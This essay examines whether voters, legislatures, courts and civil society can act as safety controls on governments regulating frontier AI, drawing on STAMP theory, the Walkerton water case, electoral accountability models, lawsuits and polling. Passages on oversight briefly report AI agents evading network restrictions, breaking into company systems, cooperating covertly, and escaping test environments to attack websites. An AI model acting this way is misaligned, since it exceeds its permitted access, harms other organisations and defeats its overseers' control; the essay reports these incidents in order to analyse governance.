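# Voters and public opinion as a control on governments in AI safety

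## What does it mean to place voters above governments in a safety control structure?

A safety control structure is a hierarchy of people and institutions in which each level sets limits on the level below it and receives information about whether those limits hold. Safety engineers draw such structures for aircraft, chemical plants and water supplies. Operators are near the bottom, with company managers above them, then regulators, and usually, at the top, the lawmakers whose rules the regulators enforce. In a democracy, lawmakers and ministers answer to voters, so voters can be treated as a further level above them. An engineer would ask the same questions about voters as about any other level, namely whether they can keep the level below them within safe limits and whether they actually do so.

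Control over governments matters for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A small number of companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and governments decide what those companies must test, disclose or refrain from doing. A government may set weak rules or fail to enforce sound ones. Somebody then has to notice and press it to do better, and if pressure fails, an election is the ordinary way to replace it.

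### One control loop

Someone taking a shower in a hotel is a controller, a person or body trying to keep something within limits, in this case the water temperature. Turning the tap is the control action. The feel of the water is feedback, which is information about how the thing under the controller is behaving. The bather also has a process model, a picture of the thing being controlled. In this case, the bather believes that the water is cold, that turning the tap left makes it hotter, and that the change takes a few seconds. People scald themselves in unfamiliar showers mostly because they misjudge the delay. They turn the tap, feel no change, and turn it further, then all the heat arrives at once, even though the tap, pipe and boiler are working properly.

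Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) seeks to explain accidents like this, in which no part breaks. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a model called STAMP, which explains accidents as failures of control rather than as the usual chain of broken parts. One of her cases is a chemical reactor in England. Programmers had set its computer to leave every control unchanged and sound an alarm if a fault appeared. A warning about low gearbox oil came just after the catalyst had gone in, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer therefore held the cooling at a low flow, as specified, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air.

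Leveson takes four conditions for a controller from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956). A controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, have a model of the system, and be able to find out what state the system is in. Leveson, Daouk and colleagues (2003), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Safety Engineering*, call these the goal, action, model and observability conditions. The scalded bather failed only the model condition, which was enough to cause the scalding.

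Applied to voters, each condition becomes a question of fact. Do voters want the government to keep AI safe, and want it enough to give up something else for it? Can they influence the government between elections, or only at them? Do they know roughly who decides what? Can they find out what the companies and the government are doing? An electorate could meet three of these conditions and still have no control. For example, voters who care a great deal about AI safety and understand it well cannot control the government if they don't have the facts.

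Voters might meet even the model condition, which looks the hardest, although few of them will ever understand how a frontier AI system works. Leveson notes that the model a controller needs varies enormously. A thermostat needs only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a very large number. Voters might manage with a rule almost as simple as a thermostat's, which is to vote out whoever was in charge if things went badly. That rule requires no knowledge of AI, but it does require harm that people can see and trace to somebody on the ballot, and it corrects nothing until the harm has happened.

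### Two pictures of who stands at the top

Jens Rasmussen's group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. When they compared their designs with accident records, they found they had to study the operators, then the managers who arranged the operators' work, and eventually the laws meant to make managers care about safety. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a hierarchy with government at the top, followed by regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the hazardous work itself. Laws, regulations, company policy and plans pass down the hierarchy, while work reports, incident reports and accident analyses pass back up.

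The public appears twice in this diagram, but not as a level. "Public Opinion" is beside the government level, and "Changing political climate and public awareness" is listed in a column of outside pressures, along with market conditions, levels of education and the pace of technological change. Rasmussen treats the public as something that pushes on the system and that planners must allow for.

Rasmussen argues that higher levels of control are needed because people near the work, under pressure to save money and effort, move gradually towards the edge of what is safe. Each step looks reasonable to them. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, people in different departments had made separate decisions about cargo, passengers, schedules and docking, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. Someone at a higher level has to keep the work within safe limits, which requires the right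 priorities, competence and good information. Good information matters because, as Rasmussen writes, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

Leveson's hierarchy resembles Rasmussen's and has two parts, one for developing a system and one for operating it. Congress and the state legislatures are at the top of both. They act on the levels below by passing laws and by setting up and funding regulators. They learn whether this works from government reports, hearings and testimony, lobbying by interest groups and, Leveson adds, accidents. The next level down contains regulatory agencies, industry and user associations, unions, insurance companies and the courts. Leveson includes no box for voters, but writes that the structure exists because individuals can no longer control the risks around them and so demand that government do it for them.

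Putting voters above Congress therefore adds a level that neither engineer drew. The relationship fits the definition of control, because voters can remove the people below them and receive some information about how those people behave. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, also uses "control" broadly enough to include culture, insurance, the law and even self-interest. But a relationship can fit the definition and still have very little effect. If voters turn out to push governments in no particular direction, or only after a disaster, they are better described as part of Rasmussen's weather than as a controller.

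### Where the delays come from

The bather had trouble because of the lags between a change in the world, the controller learning of it, and the response taking effect. Leveson classifies these lags by where they occur in the control loop. Dead time is the delay before a command has any effect on the machinery that carries it out. Time constants describe how slowly the controlled process responds. Feedback delays arise because sensors take readings only at intervals.

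Leveson's time lags all have political counterparts. A new legislature needs months or years to turn a mandate into a law (dead time). Companies need time to change how they train and test models after the law takes effect (a time constant). Voters hear about the results only now and then, through a news story or an official report (a feedback delay). Fixed election dates add a lag that doesn't fit neatly under any of Leveson's terms, because voters may already know what they want to do but have to wait for the next election to do it.

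Rasmussen thought the real difficulty was that the levels change at different speeds. Technology changes fast, management more slowly, and legislation and regulation more slowly still. Rasmussen cites a figure of six to ten years as the time American regulators typically needed to work out detailed safety rules, which is one reason lawmakers turned to general duties that leave the details to employers. Leveson describes the same remedy of handing control to the lower levels, which learn sooner what is going on. For frontier AI, that would mean leaving much of the decision to the companies, which do know first but are also under the strongest commercial pressure. In Rasmussen's account, this pressure makes organisations drift towards unsafe practice, so the remedy reduces delay by giving up some of the control that the upper levels were meant to provide.

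### The water at Walkerton

The fullest example of a STAMP analysis that extends up to an elected government concerns the contamination of drinking water in Walkerton, a small town in Ontario. In May 2000, heavy rain washed manure into a shallow well there. More than 2,300 people, about half the town, fell ill, and seven died.

*Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, working paper, December 2004) modelled the case with two kinds of feedback loop. In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more change in the same direction. In a balancing loop, a change triggers something that counteracts it, as when a bather feels the water getting too hot and cools it. One of the balancing loops, called "Public Awareness", is the nearest thing in this literature to a model of the public as a safety control.

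The loop begins when the risk of bacterial infection rises and more people become infected. People with intestinal symptoms suspect the water, and public awareness of the problem grows. Those who are aware stop drinking the water or boil it first. Their precautions slow the growth of the infection risk, and so the risk comes down. The loop models people protecting themselves and does not include voting, complaining or writing to a minister. It works only because a household can boil its own water. It is hard to think of an equivalent precaution against the failure of a frontier AI model that somebody else operates.

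The loop was slow even for water. Contamination began entering the system around 12 May. Widespread symptoms appeared on 18 May, and the health authorities advised residents to boil water on 21 May. About half the residents heard the advice that day, and some were still drinking tap water on 23 May, the day after the first death.

The politics is in a different loop of the larger diagram from which Leveson took this one. When government oversight falls, accidents become more frequent. More accidents should weaken the public pressure to cut regulation and red tape, so oversight recovers and accidents fall again. This is also a balancing loop, but there is a long delay between the cut in oversight and the first accidents. During that delay, people take the absence of accidents as a sign that the rules were unnecessary, and the pressure to cut them grows. The diagram shows the direction of each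 influence but not its size, and Leveson drew it with the official inquiry's findings available, so it is better evidence of how such a loop can fail than of how often that happens.

The Ontario case is still instructive because so many of the people involved were elected officials or voters. Elected commissioners oversaw the town's water utility. They knew little about water and focused mainly on finances. When they received a critical inspection report in 1998, they accepted the manager's word that he would fix the problems. Residents had pressed the utility to use less chlorine because they disliked the taste. In 1995, the province elected a conservative government hostile to red tape. The environment ministry lost 42% of its budget and 900 of its 2,400 monitoring and enforcement staff, although some cuts had begun before the election. The province closed its own water-testing laboratories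 in 1996 and did not legally require private ones to report bad results to the authorities.

The provincial ombudsman, the auditor, the environmental commissioner, campaign groups and the ministry's own officials all objected. In 1998 Walkerton's council wrote to the premier asking the province to resume testing, but got no reply. The voters had already used their control action, the vote, though presumably few of them meant to vote for worse water. The deaths came roughly a parliamentary term after the laboratories closed, and in that time the people who could see the danger had no authority over the people who could act.

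Leveson and colleagues go through this structure and ask where the four conditions broke down at each level. They finish with the provincial government and do not ask the same question about the electorate that chose it.

### The chain for frontier AI in the United States

Engineers have only recently begun to use these methods on frontier AI (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026), and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists it as an open question whether STAMP will prove as useful there as elsewhere. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) argues that STAMP can cover failures that begin in governance as well as in software. The rows below give a rough outline of the American structure with voters added at the top. The executive (the president or a governor, with the officials and agencies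 under them) takes up two rows because its leaders and its agencies can disagree.

| Level | What it can do to the levels below | What it hears from below |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Elect or remove legislators, governors and the president | News, campaigns, own experience, accidents |
| Congress and state legislatures | Pass laws, fund agencies, hold hearings | Testimony, government reports, lobbying |
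| Executive: president, governors and their appointees | Issue orders, choose agency heads, set priorities for enforcement | Agency reports, advisers, company briefings |
| Executive: agencies | Write rules, inspect, investigate, penalise | Company filings, audits, incident reports, whistleblowers |
| Companies | Train, test, restrict or withdraw models | Test results, monitoring, users' reports |
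| Models | (the process under control) | |

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that a deployed model's safeguards must always match or exceed its capabilities. A company can enforce this constraint directly by testing each model and holding back those whose capabilities exceed their safeguards. An agency can enforce it only by checking on the company, and only if a legislature has given it the power and staff to do so. Voters can only favour politicians who will make sure all this happens over those who won't. By the time the constraint reaches the ballot, it has lost nearly all its technical content and must compete with everything else people want. Rasmussen made the same point about society's goals in general, noting that safety has a high priority but so do employment and the balance of trade.

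Civil society, meaning organised groups outside government and business such as campaign groups, unions, churches, research institutes and the press, has no row in the table because it commands nobody. The same problem arises in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), which maps the control structure around a Dutch city's software for deciding who qualifies for welfare. The groups in the study had no formal authority over the city. When they got their way, they did so by influencing people who had authority, through research, policy briefs and public campaigns. Together with city staff and the municipal ombudsmen, who report to the elected council, they also identified hazards that nobody could have seen from the city's public register of algorithms alone, including the difficulty of contesting a wrong decision. The study had eight participants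 in one city, so it shows what such groups can contribute but little about how regularly they do. It still suggests placing civil society alongside the upward channels, where it collects information that officials have not published and puts it into a form that voters and legislators can use.

In a safety control structure, courts can act on both companies and governments. Leveson places them beside regulators, controlling companies through case law and penalties, and notes that people tend to turn to courts when no regulator has authority. Courts can also rule against the executive, which makes them one of the few controls on it that can act between elections. Governments know that courts can constrain them. For example, after officials warned Ontario's government that its cuts might expose it to negligence suits, it passed a law barring people from suing over the environment minister's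 failure to apply the rules.

### Where the hierarchy is only an approximation

Some of the table's problems come from the US constitution. American voters choose both Congress and the president, who can veto what Congress passes, so voters act on two levels at once. The states also have a separate hierarchy of control over the same companies. Leveson and colleagues warn that accidents are especially likely where several controllers share a responsibility without coordinating, as happened in Walkerton. The town's mayor and the local health inspector both read the unfavorable 1998 inspection report. The mayor assumed that the utility would deal with it, and the inspector filed it, assuming that the ministry would.

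An electorate is also made up of millions of people with different goals and different beliefs about the world, which an election combines crudely. This makes it close to a system with no single controller, a kind of system that Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not yet fully address.

The main difficulty is that influence runs up the hierarchy as well as down. Rasmussen's map of the shipping industry, based on ferry and supertanker accidents, has an arrow from the industry to legislators. It shows shipowners influencing the classification societies that were supposed to check their vessels, and the two groups cooperating and failing to inform legislators adequately. Leveson lists lobbying as feedback, and companies do use it to tell Congress things it needs to know. But they also use it to influence the legislators who are supposed to control them, and the same meeting can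 serve both purposes.

Voters are easier to mislead than legislators because they cannot summon witnesses or order an inspection. Much of what they know about AI comes from the companies that build it and the governments that are supposed to restrain those companies. Residents of Walkerton, Ontario, were in the same position in May 2000. The manager of the town's water utility already had lab results showing contamination when he told the health authorities that the water was fine. They believed him and told the public the same.

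## By what means can voters, legislatures and civil society constrain an executive?

Votes, subpoenas and petitions all put pressure on a government, but it is free to ignore some of them. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or change it while that still makes a difference. By this definition, people who can only warn, audit or publish do not have control. They wrote the definition with AI companies in mind, but it works just as well for governments, where it separates what voters, legislatures and civil society can compel from what they can only request.

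### Elections as punishment and as choice

American voters' main power over officeholders is to vote them out. They elect the president, Congress, governors, state legislators and, in most states, the attorney general, who can sue AI companies. They don't elect the heads of federal agencies. Some states let voters recall state officials before their terms end, but voters can't recall a president or a member of Congress.

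In about half the states, voters can also make or repeal laws by ballot measure. A successful measure binds the state's executive like any other law, although courts can strike it down and Congress can preempt it by barring states from making or enforcing their own laws on the subject. There is no national ballot measure, so Americans cannot legislate directly on federal AI policy. Between elections they can write letters, call and march, but the government does not have to do what they ask.

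Voters can remove officials but cannot compel them to take particular actions while in office. Political scientists have two main theories of how elections might still influence what officials do.

John Ferejohn's *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986) treats elections as a way of sanctioning past conduct. In Ferejohn's model, voters cannot see an officeholder's effort (*a*), only the result, which is effort multiplied by circumstances (*θ*). They set a standard, *K*, and re-elect anyone whose results reach it. The officeholder, who can see the circumstances, needs to make an effort of *K/θ* to survive, and does so only if another term is worth it. The officeholder will therefore be lazy if voters set the standard too low, and will give up in bad circumstances if they set it too high. Ferejohn also found that voters lose most of their control if each of them judges by personal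 benefit, because the officeholder can play them off against one another, so they do better to judge how the whole country has done.

The threat of being voted out works poorly against rare disasters. Suppose a president lets companies run a one-in-twenty risk of catastrophe over a four-year term. Nineteen times out of twenty, no catastrophe will have happened by the next election. The threat also works only on officeholders who want to be re-elected. A second-term American president cannot be re-elected, so voters can only punish other candidates from the same party.

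James Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) argues that voters mainly try to select good types, meaning competent people who share their aims and would behave well even if nobody were watching. Voters then treat past conduct as evidence of what a politician is like. Fearon points out that term limits are popular, which would be odd if voters relied on the threat of defeat to keep politicians honest.

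Fearon's model also shows why the threat of being voted out is weak. By election day the incumbent has already acted, and punishing them gains voters nothing. If the candidates differ at all, voters do best to pick whoever will govern better from now on, even if that means keeping an incumbent who fell short of the standard. Politicians can foresee this, so they have less reason to meet the standard.

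Selection is especially useful for AI safety because it can work before anything has gone wrong. But voters have to tell which candidates care about AI safety, and a candidate who doesn't can easily claim to. Voting records are harder to fake than speeches, but many candidates have no record on AI.

### One vote on many issues

Voters also have to use the same vote for every issue. Suppose five voters are choosing between Party A and Party B. They care equally about three issues, and each votes for the party they agree with on most of them.

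| | AI safety | Health care | Taxes | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | A | B | **A** |
| Voter 2 | A | B | A | **A** |
| Voter 3 | B | A | A | **A** |
| Voter 4 | B | B | B | **B** |
| Voter 5 | B | B | B | **B** |
| Majority | B | B | B | **A** |

Suppose five voters choose between two parties on the basis of three issues, one of which is AI safety. Party A can win by three votes to two even though, on each issue, three of the five voters prefer Party B's position. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. It arises entirely because each voter must express three opinions with one vote, not because any of them is ignorant or careless.

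Real elections involve far more than three issues, and voters give them very different weights. The winner also can't tell from the result which issue decided it. A ballot measure avoids this problem by putting a single question to voters, but local measures mostly cover matters like land use, so a town can refuse a data centre but has no say in how a company trains its models.

### What a legislature can compel

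Congress constrains the executive most firmly by passing a statute. The president can veto it, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override. Once a statute is in force, agencies must obey it and courts can enforce its specific requirements, but vague wording leaves the executive more discretion. Many statutes used to let one house of Congress cancel particular executive decisions, but the Supreme Court ended that in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Reversing an executive decision now usually takes a new law, which the president can veto.

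Congress also controls funding, and agencies may not spend money it has not appropriated. This power can stop an agency from doing something, but it is a poor way to make the agency do something well. Congress can pay for an office of model testers but cannot make the agency's leaders act on what the testers find. Cutting funds is even less useful for AI safety, where the usual complaint is that the executive does too little. Ontario's cuts to its environment ministry before the Walkerton outbreak show the danger of a legislature taking money from the body that does the checking.

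A congressional committee can investigate by holding a hearing, but the witnesses it invites may decline. It can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Subpoenas work better on companies than on the executive, because the Justice Department, which is part of the executive, decides whether to prosecute anyone who defies one. A committee can instead ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but such cases can outlast the Congress that brought them.

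The Senate can refuse to confirm the president's choice to run an agency, but it can't pick somebody else or dismiss the person later. Congress can remove an official or a president only if a majority of the House impeaches them and two-thirds of the Senate convicts them, and the Senate has never convicted a president. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, a simple majority of the House of Commons can bring down the government at any time. This seldom happens, because the government's own party usually holds that majority.

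### Patrols and alarms

Congress uses few of these powers day to day, and critics have long accused it of neglecting oversight. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz disputed the charge in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), which distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems by sampling an agency's work through reports, studies and hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine what agencies do, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

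McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to respond to complaints about agencies rather than monitor them routinely. Legislators then waste no time on agencies that are behaving well, they earn gratitude from the people whose complaints they settle, and others pay for most of the monitoring. Congress may therefore have more control over agencies than its apparent inactivity suggests.

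AI campaign groups would naturally raise the alarm, but much of the system they would need is missing. McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind agencies straying from laws that Congress had passed, but Congress has stopped short of regulating AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Groups mostly complain that there is no rule, and about companies more than agencies, and no agency has a clear duty to respond.

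Groups also have to know that something is wrong. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues they did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Outsiders could not have raised the alarm before then. Once the attack was public, members of Congress called for urgent action, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, but individual members cannot issue a subpoena without a committee.

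Employees of AI companies know more about the technology than the public does. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk then surged, and calls by the heads of AI companies for a slowdown added to it, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). One employee's warning can do little more than draw attention, and Coxon had no power to stop anything.

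The deeper problem with alarms is that they usually go off after harm has begun. This is acceptable if an agency has wrongly refused someone a pension, since it can pay the money later. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that control over an irreversible decision means being able to prevent it. For the worst AI risks, then, Congress would need the patrols that McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reasons to avoid.

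### What civil society can compel

Campaign groups, unions and the press have no authority of their own over an executive, but they can use procedures that legislatures have created. A federal agency must respond to a freedom-of-information request, though it may withhold a good deal of information. It must also answer petitions for new rules and respond to serious objections to the rules it proposes, but it does not have to agree with them.

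Information requests and court challenges favour specialists. In the Dutch welfare-software study, staff of campaign groups told de Troya and colleagues that ordinary citizens would struggle with an information request, and that journalists, academics and groups like their own were more likely to use one. Going to court is even harder because it requires evidence. The city's public register listed two risk assessments by officials but did not include the findings. When the researchers were allowed to read one, they found that officials had given no error rate for the software because they considered errors too marginal to quantify.

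The gap in the law also limits lawsuits against the federal executive over AI safety. Courts can cancel unlawful agency decisions and order an agency to do something it has wrongly failed to do. But the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that courts can order an agency to act only when the law requires that specific step. If Congress has never required an agency to set safety standards for frontier AI, a court cannot order the agency to set them.

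### The suit against the developers

That gap may be why four nonprofits sued the companies instead. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. They relied on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers harm to the public's health and enjoyment. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs quoted the companies' own leaders on AI's dangers and cited incidents in which models had escaped test environments and attacked government websites.

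Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- using AI to build better AI, over and over
- trying to build AI that is as capable as people in general, or far more so
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
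- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to control

The groups first have to show that they are entitled to sue. In 2004 California's voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits under this law to plaintiffs who have lost money or property. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice it objects to. This is probably why the nonprofits claim, as Swenson reports, that the companies' models forced them to divert resources from other planned work.

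If the groups won, a company that defied the order would be in contempt of court. But the order would bind only the companies in the suit, not other developers in America or abroad, and it would not oblige the federal executive to do anything. California judges may also decline to issue orders under this law that would require them to settle complex economic policy, as a freeze on frontier AI certainly would. Even a losing suit could be useful if it got far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents. By 13 November no judge had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

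State governments have also gone to court. In September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary order against OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reported that the order would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. In October eight states sued OpenAI, seeking financial penalties and a ban on developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

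After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. This is the closest any of these cases has come to a result, but no court ordered the pause, and the filing may not have caused it. Several heads of AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, had backed a slower pace the same month.

Lawsuits can also push in the opposite direction. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, describes another case in which the plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. An agency has a quicker way to obtain documents. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for records about safety incidents on 14 October. The executive therefore already had some of the power that campaigners were asking a court to use.

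### Two public statements

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, organised a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist. Only governments could impose such a ban, and the statement did not oblige any government to consider one. At most, politicians could learn from the signatures that people who rarely agree would support a ban.

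The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the second statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that both safety researchers and supporters of rapid AI development signed. Sarah Gardner, a co-founder of Heat Initiative, which had gone to court six days earlier, also signed.

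This statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the organisation behind the statement. The share sale still went ahead and raised more than $81 billion. The criticism may have kept some investors away, but evidently not enough to matter. The signers asked readers to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power but did not name a law to pass or an official who should act, so a politician who agreed with them would still have had to work out what to do.

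### How each action could be unsafe

Even an action with legal force can make things worse. Analysts use STPA, the hazard analysis method from the previous section, to find unsafe control actions, which lead to danger because they are missing, wrong, badly timed, stopped too soon or kept up too long. In the table below, the danger is that a company trains or releases a model whose capabilities exceed its safeguards.

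| Control action | Missing | Wrong | Badly timed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters retain or replace officeholders | They keep an official who ignored clear warnings. | They replace an official who enforced sound rules with one who will drop them. | They remove a careless official only after a disaster. | They change the governing party so often that no safety policy lasts, or keep a party for its old record after its policy has changed. |
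| Congress enacts mandatory safety standards | It passes nothing, and companies set their own limits. | It requires tests that miss the dangerous capability, or replaces strong state laws with a weak federal one. | The standards take effect after companies have released the models. | The law expires while the danger remains, or outdated tests stay in force and make unsafe models look safe. |
| A group seeks a court order | No group sues, because none has the evidence or the right to. | It wins a freeze so broad that it also stops work on safeguards. | It sues after a company has published a model for anyone to download, or sues too early and loses for lack of evidence. | It settles before the safeguards exist, or keeps an old order in place that blocks a safer replacement. |

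Some choices in the first column, such as keeping an official in office or not suing, are often right. In Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook*, analysts therefore state the circumstances that make an action unsafe, then work out how it could come about. Voters might keep a careless official because they never heard the warnings, cared more about taxes, or had no better candidate. If both parties would leave the companies alone, voters have no safe choice, however well informed they are.

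Courts can act faster than voters, who have to wait for an election, or Congress, which has to assemble a majority. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but Florida's request for one against OpenAI, made on 28 September, was still pending more than six weeks later.

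## Do majorities want AI regulated, and how firm is that support?

To act as a control on government, voters need a goal, which here would be a government that keeps AI safe. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want one. But that support may not be firm, because people give up nothing by choosing "support" in a survey, may never have thought about the subject before, and might have answered differently if offered other options.

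### What Americans tell pollsters

The most useful surveys come from organisations that don't campaign on AI and that pick people at random instead of letting anyone sign up. One is *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre questioned nearly all the same people again that summer and published both sets of answers in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a joint venture of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares figures from Pew Research Center with those of four other pollsters.

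| Pollster and dates (2026) | US adults | Question | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little | 77% | 53% |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | The same | 68% too little | 80% | 58% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
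| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Are you more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | 52% more concerned | 56% | 49% |

Few people take the opposite view. 8% told Annenberg that the government had done too much, and 8% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly. Most of those who did not want more regulation thought the present amount was about right.

Support is higher still for particular safeguards. In September 2026, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In 2025, 97% of Americans told Gallup that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Agreement that high is so rare in American surveys that the question probably measures little more than whether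 people think rules are a good thing.

All five surveys that Roser compared found more Americans negative than positive about AI, but the margin depended on which answers people could choose. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were mostly concerned and 9% mostly excited. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good. The questions differ, but the people who choose a middle answer seem to be mainly those who would otherwise be positive.

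Some people who view AI favorably still want it regulated. In Annenberg's spring survey, 43% of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be "very positive" said the government had done too little. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, although slightly more were optimistic about its future (44%) than pessimistic (41%).

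### How far the parties differ

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want more regulation, by 22 to 24 points in Annenberg's surveys. The gap is about the same on whether AI is moving too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans say AI's risks are "very serious". The gap is only seven points on Pew's milder question about concern and excitement. Republicans seem to share the worry but feel it less strongly.

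Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done better than Donald Trump in eight areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also had the largest share of people who said the two would have done about the same (24%).

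Still, 65 points is a very large gap, and much of it must come from what people think of Trump and Harris in general. Annenberg suggests that AI divides the parties less because it is new and they have not yet taken fixed positions on it. If so, the agreement could weaken once they do.

### What changes when the alternative changes

Unlike these questions, a survey described in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) told people what they would get instead of regulation. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online and made them choose between pairs of policies.

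The first policy was mandatory standards. Companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop the models from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. The second was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did. The third was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

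| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

These answers are consistent in a way that random answers would not be. Voters as a group preferred standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation, and their widest margin was for standards over no regulation.

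The same answers also show how misleading a single question can be. Campaigners for a ban could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose one, but only 21% did when they could choose standards instead. When Quinnipiac offered adults four options on the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

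The institute ran a similar test on data centres. When voters had to choose between a local ban on data centres and allowing them with no rules for AI, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose the data centres. The institute then kept the wording of the ban but added safeguards to the alternative, including security standards, protections against extreme risks and retraining for workers. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred to allow data centres. This suggests that about a third of the ban's original supporters were objecting to the lack of rules rather than to data centres themselves. But a town voting on an actual data centre may not be offered that compromise, so the 57% could still be the better guide to how it would vote.

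Opinion on federal oversight moved less. The institute asked about it in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%:

- mandatory standards, against no regulation: 78% to 8%
- mandatory safety testing before release: 71% to 13%
- a focus on safety review, against a focus on AI's opportunities: 69% to 19%
- formal review like that for new drugs, against a light touch: 68% to 20%
- required review, against voluntary review: 65% to 22%
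- a formal review process before release: 65% to 19%
- standards led by government, against standards led by companies: 62% to 24%
- federal national-security testing of the most capable models: 59% to 23%

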